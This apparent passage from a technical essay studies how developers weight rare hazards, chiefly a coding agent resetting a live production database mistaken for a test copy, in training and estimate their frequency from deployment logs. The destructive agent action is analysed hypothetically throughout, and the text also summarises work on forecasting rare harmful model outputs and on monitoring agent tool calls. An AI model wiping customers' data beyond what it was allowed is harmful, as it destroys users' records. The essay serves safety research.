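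The worst-case rule compares 400 with 200, so the agent stops.

Minimax regret compares each choice with the best choice at the same rate. The largest regret from resetting is 200, at the highest rate, and the largest from stopping is 196, at the lowest rate. If the agent must always make the same choice, minimax regret narrowly favors stopping. If it can choose at random and resets with probability $x$, its largest expected regret is the greater of $200x$ and $196(1-x)$, which reaches its minimum of about 99 at $x\approx0.49$.

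| Rule | Agent's choice | Cost at 1 in 50,000 | Cost at 1 in 5,000 | Cost at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust an estimate of 1 in 5,000 | Resets | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Worst case | Stops | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Minimax regret, at random | Resets 49% of the time | 103 | 121 | 299 |

If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the worst-case agent wastes 160 questions per encounter and the randomizing agent wastes 81. Over 5,000 sessions with 250 encounters, the totals are 40,000 and about 20,000 wasted questions. A developer may also dislike an agent that decides at random whether to ask before wiping a database.

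This calculation treats each exposure rate as a possible environment. PAIRED would instead treat each database as an environment and compare the agent with a rival trained on that database. The regret would then be 9,800 for resetting a live database and 200 for stopping at a test copy, so the agent would reset only 2% of the time, whatever the range of rates. SAMPLR was designed to correct this flaw.

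### Is the extra caution worth it?

One objection to robust training is that it reproduces the timid driver of Jiang and colleagues, and in the example above the objection is a good one. Stopping is better than resetting only if the expected cost of a reset exceeds 200. If the rate is either 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500, the developer would have to give the higher rate a probability of at least 44% for stopping to be better. A developer who only suspects that the estimate might be ten times too low shouldn't make the agent stop every time.

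Expected harm is proportional to the exposure rate, so anyone willing to assign a probability to each possible rate can use the probability-weighted average. Defenders of robust training can answer that the developer often has no basis for those probabilities, especially for a new agent. They can add that an underestimate affects every customer's agent at once, so the losses don't average out across sessions.

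The caution also has a much smaller downside if the agent has an easy, safe option. When the user is still at work, the agent should ask under all three rules, because resetting is at least as bad as asking 4 questions anywhere in the range.

Even when the user is away, applying the worst-case rule requires only an upper limit on the rate. If the developer could show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the rule would permit the agent to reset. A count too small for a precise estimate may still provide such a limit. The robust view therefore requires some measurement, but less than a precise estimate would.

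### Choosing the mix by what remains to be learned

Others argue that the training mix need not follow deployment frequencies at all. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives a mathematical version of this view. Suppose the agent can meet $K$ situations, with deployment shares $p_k$, and the developer can afford $D$ training examples. The developer chooses the training shares $q_k$. If a single example is enough to master a situation, the probability that the agent has mastered situation $k$ by the end is $1-(1-q_k)^D$. The probability that it knows what to do in the next deployment situation is then

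$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\left[1-(1-q_k)^D\right].$$

At the best mix, moving a little of the training from one situation to another brings no gain, so $p_k(1-q_k)^{D-1}$ is the same for every situation that the mix includes. If it includes all of them, solving for $q_k$ gives

$$q_k^{*}=1-\frac{(K-1)\,p_k^{-a}}{\sum_{j}p_j^{-a}},\qquad a=\frac{1}{D-1}.$$

As $D$ grows, $a$ approaches zero, every $p_k^{-a}$ approaches 1, and the best mix approaches equal shares, whatever the deployment frequencies are. When $D$ is small, the best mix favors common situations even more than deployment does. If the formula gives a rare situation a negative share, the developer should leave it out. Novikov calls these results Proposition 9 and illustrates them with four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of deployment. The last three columns give the probability that the agent has mastered the next situation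 it meets:

| Training examples | Best mix (%) | Copying deployment | Equal shares | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5, 37.5, 0, 0 | 0.575 | 0.438 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 42.7, 34.8, 22.5, 0 | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| 20 | 28.9, 27.0, 24.3, 19.8 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

With enough training episodes, the formula's best share for a hazard depends only weakly on how often the hazard occurs in deployment. Suppose a coding agent's work consists of 1,000 equally common situations plus the disguised database, and the developer can run 50,000 episodes. If the exposure rate is 1 in 5,000, the best share for the database is about 1 in 1,030, nearly five times its deployment frequency. The best share is 1 in 990 if the rate is 1 in 500, and 1 in 1,090 if the rate is 1 in 50,000, so a hundredfold uncertainty about the rate changes the best share by about a tenth. But if the developer could run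 only 1,000 episodes and the rate was 1 in 5,000, the best share would be zero.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the agent learns each situation separately, masters it at the first encounter and never forgets it. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalization, transfer and interference between situations. If the agent can forget, rare situations need regular repetition and leaving them out is no longer best. The objective also counts every unmastered situation equally, so a developer would have to multiply $p_k$ by the harm of failure before using it for hazards.

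Of the proposition's assumptions, separate learning fails most clearly here, because the agent can't tell the live database from the test copy. The proposition therefore supports setting the training mix without estimated frequencies only for hazards that the agent can recognise. For disguised hazards, it helps to decide how much practice to add, but not how heavily to weight each episode. Novikov likewise presents the result as an answer to a question that comes before reweighting.

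A related argument comes from the training method. If the model already solves a problem on every attempt, all the attempts get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Panaganti and colleagues conclude that the value of a training problem depends on whether the model can still learn from it, not on how often it occurs. Matching the training mix to deployment would use most of the budget on routine work that the agent can already do.

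### Do weights still work in large networks?

Experiments on image classifiers give another reason to be skeptical about weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each. They gave the two classes weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Differently weighted networks agreed on 82% of test pictures on average, slightly more than networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

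A network that can label every training picture correctly faces no trade-off between examples for the training weights to influence. Its loss keeps falling as it becomes more confident, and earlier theory on linear networks showed that the boundary between the classes moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

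Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the training weights' influence, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class also had a lasting effect, which suggests resampling as an alternative to weighting. Group DRO, which trains a model to reduce its loss on the worst-performing group, also loses its effect when training runs too long. Trained to convergence on CelebA, it reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, it reached 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training.

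Later work describes two cases in which weights can still have an effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that weights keep their effect, even when the network fits all its training data, if the loss function falls more slowly for confident answers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. In their simplified model, an unweighted network learns to distinguish common classes first and rare ones much later, while suitable weights make it learn both at about the same speed. The weighted and unweighted networks eventually reach the same result, so the benefit lasts only if training stops before then.

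Much of this concern should not apply to agents. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned a language model, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to fade, whereas developers normally trained that model for 3 or 4. According to Zang and colleagues, post-training now shows a model most examples at most once. The agent also still faces a trade-off between live databases and test copies, as long as the two look alike. If developers reuse a small set of planted databases, the agent may memorize their table names, handle each one correctly, and learn nothing about how likely a database is to be live.

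In reinforcement learning, a training weight can have no effect. Suppose an agent has learned to reset every database it sees. All its attempts at a planted live database then get the same terrible score, so their advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from them, however large the weight.

The widely used method that Panaganti and colleagues build on, GRPO, also divides each advantage by the spread of scores within the task:

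$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the score of attempt $j$. On a live database, resetting scores −10,000 and stopping scores −200. On a test copy, resetting scores 0 and stopping scores −200. The division makes both gaps the same size, which removes the information that one mistake is 49 times worse than the other. Even with correct deployment weights, the algorithm would teach the agent to reset unless more than half of the lookalikes were live, although it should stop once more than 2% are. A developer who uses this method has to leave out the division or build the severity of the harm into the weights.

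## Can hazardous situations be counted in deployment logs?

Both sides of the dispute need some kind of count. A developer who weights by frequency needs an estimate of the exposure rate, and a developer who trains for the worst plausible rate needs a ceiling on it. The obvious place to look is the logs of agents already in use. The procedure resembles a survey of how common a disease is:

1. Define the hazardous situation and the unit (tool call, session or task) so precisely that two people would label the same record the same way.
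2. Draw records from the logs at random, with known probabilities.
3. Run a detector over them, usually a language model with written instructions.
4. Have people label a subsample by hand.
5. Use the hand labels to correct for the detector's mistakes.
6. Report an interval along with the estimate.

### Deciding what counts

The disguised production database makes the first step hard. A session log contains what the agent saw, and nothing the agent saw before acting shows that the database is live, so neither a detector nor a person can tell from the log up to that point.

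Sometimes a later part of the session shows that a situation was hazardous. For example, the agent resets a database, and ten minutes later the user asks where the customer records went. But a developer who counts such sessions finds only the hazards that the old agent handled badly. If the old agent reset half of the disguised databases and stopped before resetting the rest, the count would miss half of them. The count therefore measures how often the agent misbehaved, while the training weights depend on how often it met a hazard, including the times it responded well.

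The log doesn't show whether the database is live, so the developer has to check another source, such as the customer's list of live servers. A detector can reduce the number of checks. In the running example, 250 of every 5,000 sessions involve a database that looks like a test copy, and one of those 250 is live. The detector can find these sessions from the log alone, because it only has to judge whether anything in the log reveals the database's status. The developer then has to check one session in twenty. The agent's decision also depends on the share of these databases that are live, which is 1 in 250.

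Other hazards are easier to see in logs. If a user edits a file midway through a task, the log usually shows the edits, so a reader can tell that the agent could have overwritten them, whether or not it did.

### How many records a count needs

Suppose for now that every label is correct, and that a developer checks a million sessions and finds ten hazards. The best estimate is 10 per million, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 18.4 per million. If the true rate were 4.8 per million, the developer would find ten or more hazards only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 18.4 per million, they would find ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval's width relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of hazards found, so ten hazards in 10,000 sessions would give an interval of 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000.

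Finding no cases still puts an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ sessions contain no case is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. A million sessions without a case therefore rule out rates above about 3 per million, with 95% confidence, but they can't distinguish a rate of 1 per million from zero.

Putting a ceiling on a rate can take far fewer records than estimating it. In the earlier example, when the user has gone home, the agent should reset the database only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions contain a disguised live database. At the true rate of 1 in 5,000, a sample of 10,000 sessions contains two on average. A count of four or fewer would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, and the count is that low about 95% of the time. Only about 500 of the 10,000 sessions involve a lookalike, so the developer has 500 databases to look up. Estimating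 the rate to within about 20% takes a hundred cases, which requires sampling 500,000 sessions and looking up 25,000 databases. That is fifty times as many, which is a good reason to ask only for a ceiling when one would settle the decision.

All of these ranges assume that cases occur independently, which they often don't. One customer's nightly job might connect to the same badly named server every time and supply eight of the ten cases. The usual remedy is to resample whole customers instead of single sessions when computing the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the equivalent for peer review, resampling its 82 papers 10,000 times and keeping all the comments on each paper together. A language model had judged whether comments by different reviewers were similar.

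### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Few developers can check half a million sessions by hand, so a detector does most of the reading, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the share of hazardous records that it flags. Its specificity, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the share of harmless records that it leaves unflagged. If the true exposure rate is $p$, the detector flags a share $m$ of all records:

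$$m=\mathrm{Se}\,p+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p).$$

The first term is the real hazards that it catches and the second is its false alarms. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $m=(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,p+(1-\mathrm{Sp})$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{m+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for rates measured by language models, with the model's error rates estimated from hand-labelled examples. The paper adds a confidence interval and a method for allocating the hand labels to make that interval narrower.

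The correction works well for common events. To see what happens with rare ones, take a hazard that occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. A million sessions come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

About 98% of the flags are false. Counting every flag as real gives a rate of 1 in 197, which is about fifty times too high. The correction gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000 if the developer knows the specificity exactly. If the developer believes it is 99.6%, they will subtract only 4,000 false alarms, count the other 1,080 flags as real, and estimate a rate of roughly 1 in 740. If they believe it is 99.4%, the estimated rate is negative.

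A mistake about sensitivity matters much less than one about the false-positive rate. If the detector catches 60% of hazards but the developer assumes 80%, the corrected rate is a quarter too low. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Missed cases can lower a measured rate by at most the share missed, but false alarms raise it in proportion to the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, and that ratio grows without limit as the true rate falls.

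Measuring the specificity precisely enough with hand labels would be too expensive. To estimate a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 20% of that rate, the developer would need about 20 million labelled harmless sessions. A random sample of that size would contain about 2,000 hazards, so the developer could estimate the rate by counting them.

Published corrections for judge error have had problems even with events much more common than these hazards. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimates how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalog. For one catalog, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper set the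 corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. This is reasonable for its purpose, but the same rule would assign a rate of zero to a hazard found in 1 of 5,000 sessions.

A detector that flags nothing can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines agents that handled customers' transactions in production. The language-model judge had a recall of about 0.2, and in one batch it flagged nothing although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When $m$ is zero, the formula can only give zero or a negative number. The upper bound on the hazard rate has to account for missed hazards. If the detector catches a fifth of them, a million sessions without a flag rule out only rates above 15 per million. This assumes the detector's recall is at least as high on these sessions as on the ones used to test it.

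*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when the model under observation changes. The denominator $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$ is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality, and any error in the numerator grows as J shrinks. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. Using one model's error rates for both can then make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the truth. A developer who calibrates a detector on one agent's logs therefore has to check it again on the next agent's. For rare hazards, however, checking J is not enough. The corrected rate from the detector in the table is useless even though its J is 0.795, which is higher than any in Fiedler's two main case studies.

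The correction remains impractical even if the developer only needs a ceiling on the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a ceiling on the true rate into a ceiling on the flag rate. With the detector above, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 sessions becomes a flag rate of 0.58%. If disguised databases actually occur in 1 in 5,000 sessions, the detector will flag about 0.52%. To distinguish these two flag rates, the developer would have to label more than 30,000 harmless sessions, whereas hand-checking 10,000 random sessions would usually be enough to show that the true rate is below the ceiling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge and constrains the judge's errors. For a hazard this rare, the constraints would have to fix the false-positive rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

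Another group of methods, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares with Rogan and Gladen's, starts from the hazard rate in a random hand-labelled subsample. If the detector happens to flag a larger share of the subsample than of the whole pool, the subsample probably contains too many hazards, and the method lowers the estimate a little. A poor detector makes this adjustment less useful without biasing the result. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, give the gain in precision as

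$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\varphi)R^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of records with hand labels and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true labels that the cheap signals explain. Their own method of this kind gained a factor of 2.7 to 11 on eight benchmarks. In the rare-hazard example, the flags explain only 1.25% of the variation, because nearly all of them are false. Running the detector would then be worth about as much as 1.3% more hand labels.

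### Letting the detector choose what people read

A detector that is useless as a substitute for hand labels can still be very good at finding the records that deserve them. Flagged sessions in the example are about 160 times as likely to be hazardous as an average session. So the developer gives every record a risk score, samples high-scoring records more often, has people label the sample, and undoes the oversampling with weights. If the sample includes record $i$ with probability $\rho_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate for $N$ records is

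$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\rho_i}.$$

A record chosen with probability 1/100 represents 100 records. Each hazard enters the sum with probability $\rho_i$ and is weighted by $1/\rho_i$, so on average it counts exactly once, by the same identity used for the training weights.

Suppose the detector sorts the same million sessions into three groups, and the developer can afford 10,000 hand labels:

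| Detector score | Sessions | Hazards among them | Hand labels | Sessions each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 18 | 3,000 | 16.7 |
| Low | 945,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 189 |

The labellers will find about 33 hazards, where a purely random sample of 10,000 would contain one. The estimate averages 100 hazards per million, with a standard error of about 28. A random sample would need about 114,000 labels to match that standard error. The developer doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity, because the labellers decide what counts as a hazard and inaccurate detector scores only make the estimate noisier.

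The developer spends half the labels on the low group, even though they will almost certainly turn up no hazards there, because otherwise the estimate would omit any hazard that the detector systematically overlooks.

Online platforms already measure rare violations this way, and Pinterest has published a detailed account. Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy, which is an exposure rate per view. Every day, the system gives each item a sampling weight,

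$$\text{views}\times(\text{risk score}^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

in which the small number $\epsilon$ keeps every item's chance above zero. Pinterest sets $\gamma$ to 1. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. With typical budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The system has run daily for more than a year.

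Dobi and colleagues also tested how much to oversample in a simulation. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At $\gamma=4$, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$ because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated the estimate. When they made the risk scores much less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63%.

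Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, so false alarms are again a problem. The company writes its labelling instructions to keep false alarms rare, and has people check a random subsample drawn by the same design. It applies Rogan and Gladen's correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias of the model's labels relative to people's labels approaches the smallest change the measurement can detect. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is as low as 1 in 10,000. The measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users, which is relevant to agents' incident reports.

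Human labelers make errors too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment that varied the share of positives among items with known answers. When that share rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer positives and raised more false alarms. People who almost never see a hazard will presumably tend to overlook one, so a developer should mix known hazards into the logs they label.

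False alarms by labellers distort the estimate more. A single one in the low-score group of the table adds 189 hazards to an estimate that should be 100. If labellers wrongly marked 1 harmless session in 1,000 as hazardous, the estimate would be about eleven times too high. The positive labels in that group are few enough to recheck. When a Pinterest measurement jumps, the company has policy experts review the positive labels that influence it most.

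### What developers have counted so far

OpenAI has counted rare, high-stakes situations in ChatGPT traffic. According to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure exposure because they describe the user's situation, not the quality of the model's reply. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that such conversations are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce the lower figure even if no users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

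For agents, the nearest equivalent is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. They gave Claude, the company's model, each call with the instructions and conversation that led up to it. They used Claude to score the call's risk and the agent's independence from 1 to 10, and to classify whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

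Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

With almost a million calls, the sampling error in the 0.8% figure is less than 0.02 percentage points either way. Labelling errors could matter far more. If Claude had the same error rates as the detector in the earlier example, the true share of irreversible actions would be just under 0.4%. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the sampled records. The checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the human involvement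 figure as an upper bound.

The labels also don't distinguish real use from tests. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups of calls, including one that involved planting backdoors to steal access keys, were security evaluations. When a hazard is rare, even a little test traffic can account for most of the count. Suppose 1% of sessions are customers' safety tests, and a tenth of those contain a mock production database. Tests would then add 1 hazard per 1,000 sessions, five times the real rate, and the combined rate would be about 1 in 835. A developer who used that rate to set training weights would give the hazard six times the weight it should have.

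The sample could also heavily over-represent long workflows. If a tenth of sessions made 500 calls each and the rest made 10, the long sessions would make up 85% of the sample. Dividing each call's weight by the number of calls in its session would correct for this, but Anthropic doesn't know that number for sessions on its public interface.

The same method could come closer to measuring exposure if Claude were asked to judge, for each call, whether an irreversible action was available to the agent, instead of whether the agent took one.

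### Rates too low for any sample

Some hazards may be too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Researchers have developed ways to estimate very low rates for language models, but so far they have used them to estimate how often models misbehave rather than how often they meet hazardous situations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model doesn't answer the same query in the same way every time. A query that got a safe answer in testing may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers measure this probability for each test query, then use the riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query will be in a larger deployment. Let $P_n$ be the probability that only 1 in $n$ queries exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that far enough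 into the tail

$$\log\frac1n\approx a\,\psi_n+b,\qquad \psi_n=-\log(-\log P_n).$$

The method fits the line to the ten highest values of $\psi$ and extends it, so $-\log P_n$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If $P_n$ is 0.0001 for the top 1 in 100 queries and 0.001 for the top 1 in 1,000, $-\log P_n$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

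When Jones and colleagues predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. They tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the sample, and always drew the sample and deployment queries from the same source.

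In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model answers a given query harmfully. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could measure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

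They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one query to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28%. An agent's failure probability may be just as sensitive to the details of a hazard, so a developer should measure it across many versions of the disguised database. The experiments covered only single replies by models that don't reason before answering, and the researchers leave agents to future work.

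Both methods take the queries as given, so they can help estimate how often an agent fails once it meets a hazard, but not how often it meets one. They would be hard to adapt for that purpose. Angell and colleagues can compute their weights because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give, but a developer has no such probability for a customer having a live database that looks like a test copy. A developer could try extrapolating the tail of a detector's risk scores, as Jones and colleagues do with misbehaviour, but would have to assume that the scores still track the hazard beyond the range anyone has checked.

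The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued for estimating the probability of events so rare that billions of samples might not contain one. In one example, a network triggers a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. The organization acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

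Multiplying probabilities can also help estimate exposure. Suppose the developer is most worried about disguised live databases that have no backup. If 1 session in 20 involves a lookalike, 1 lookalike in 250 is live, and 1 in 100 of those has no backup, the exposure rate is 1 in 500,000 sessions. The developer has to measure each share among the cases that meet the earlier conditions. Customers who name their live databases carelessly may also be careless about backups. If 1 in 10 of their databases has no backup, using the average for all databases, 1 in 100, would give an exposure rate ten times too low. The share without backups is the hardest to measure, because even 25,000 lookalikes would include only about 100 live databases to check.

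## How much can be counted under privacy limits?

The counts described so far require someone to draw sessions at random from the logs and read them. Privacy rules limit both steps. Developers are not allowed to use some records, and they often see the others only as totals, with small groups removed or random noise added. For rare hazards, the missing records can cause larger errors than the noise.

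### Records that developers may not use

In OpenAI's July 2026 study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For the main experiments, they used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and everything sent through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. The researchers say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

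That slice may be good enough for studying how a chatbot talks to consumers. But businesses own most production databases, and a coding agent would meet them mainly in the traffic that the study left out. Suppose a developer's million sessions divide like this:

| Traffic | Sessions | Disguised production databases | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 600,000 | 20 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Excluded | 400,000 | 180 | 1 in 2,222 |
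| All | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1 in 5,000 |

A perfect count of the usable sessions gives a rate six times too low, and a training weight of 0.00033 instead of 0.002. Collecting more usable sessions only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. In general, if the excluded traffic holds a share $b$ of the sessions and a share $h$ of the hazards, the estimate equals the true rate multiplied by $(1-h)/(1-b)$. That factor is 0.1/0.6 here, but the developer can't calculate it because they know $b$ and not $h$.

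A ceiling on the rate is easier to defend. Given the usable count, the overall rate stays below 1 in 1,000 sessions, the earlier limit for resetting while the user is away, as long as fewer than 1 in 408 excluded sessions contain the hazard. That threshold is over 70 times the rate in the usable sessions. A developer who knows a little about business customers might be able to argue that the excluded sessions fall below it, but without that knowledge the developer can't set a ceiling.

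The developer could also ask some business customers for permission to count hazardous situations, then weight the volunteers to match all customers by size and industry. This works only if volunteers resemble the companies of the same size and industry that refuse. They may not, since a company that guards its logs may also label its servers carefully. OpenAI's coding simulation for GPT-6 Astra used tasks from its own staff, which avoids the need for customers' permission, but staff at an AI company are not typical customers.

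### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study usage without having people read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into groups, often thousands of them.
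3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A language model reads 50 summaries from each remaining group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks each description, and Clio removes the group if the description could identify a person or a small organization.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

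In a test of Clio on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. In another test, on 19,476 invented conversations about 20 topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. The topics averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the result is weak evidence of how well Clio would classify rare hazards.

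Published results from Clio exclude business customers. The Clio paper doesn't give the minimum group sizes, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies ways to extract private information from Clio's output, uses 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, a hazard found in 1 of 5,000 sessions would be missing from the results for a sample of 100,000, because only about 20 sessions would contain it. In its study of agents, Anthropic set minimums for both tool calls and customers, and it acknowledges that tasks performed by only a few customers don't appear in the results. So a hazard that only three customers encounter would be left out, however often they encounter it.

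A larger sample wouldn't help count the disguised databases. A million sessions contain 200 of them, but also 49,800 real test copies that look the same. Clio would summarize both kinds of session as a request to reset a test database, so it would put them all in one large group. That group would pass every filter, but the hazard wouldn't appear in its description.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. But when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. So the company can look for rare events in its logs, and its own rules determine who may do so and why. Those searches are meant to catch people who break its usage policy. A customer with a badly named database hasn't broken that policy,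 so a developer would need some other justification for counting hazards.

### Differential privacy

Minimum sizes also protect people less than they seem to. Suppose the minimum is 50, and someone uses 49 fake accounts to submit conversations about a particular person's illness. If the group then appears in the results, they learn that at least one other conversation about it exists. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues warn in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) that fabricated inputs can inflate a group this way.

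Differential privacy prevents this by making the published result partly random. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two sets of records that differ by one record. A method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, including one more record makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

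Suppose ten users out of a million have met a certain hazard, and each user contributes one record. A trusted counter adds up the true answers, then adds a random integer $x$ drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. Adding or removing one user changes the true count by at most one, so the probability of publishing any given number changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 97% of the time.

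The noise added for privacy increases the error only slightly. Even without it, a count of ten has a sampling error of about 3.2 as an estimate of the underlying rate, and the noise raises the total error to about 3.5. The noise also stays the same size as the logs grow, so it would hardly matter with ten million users and a hundred cases.

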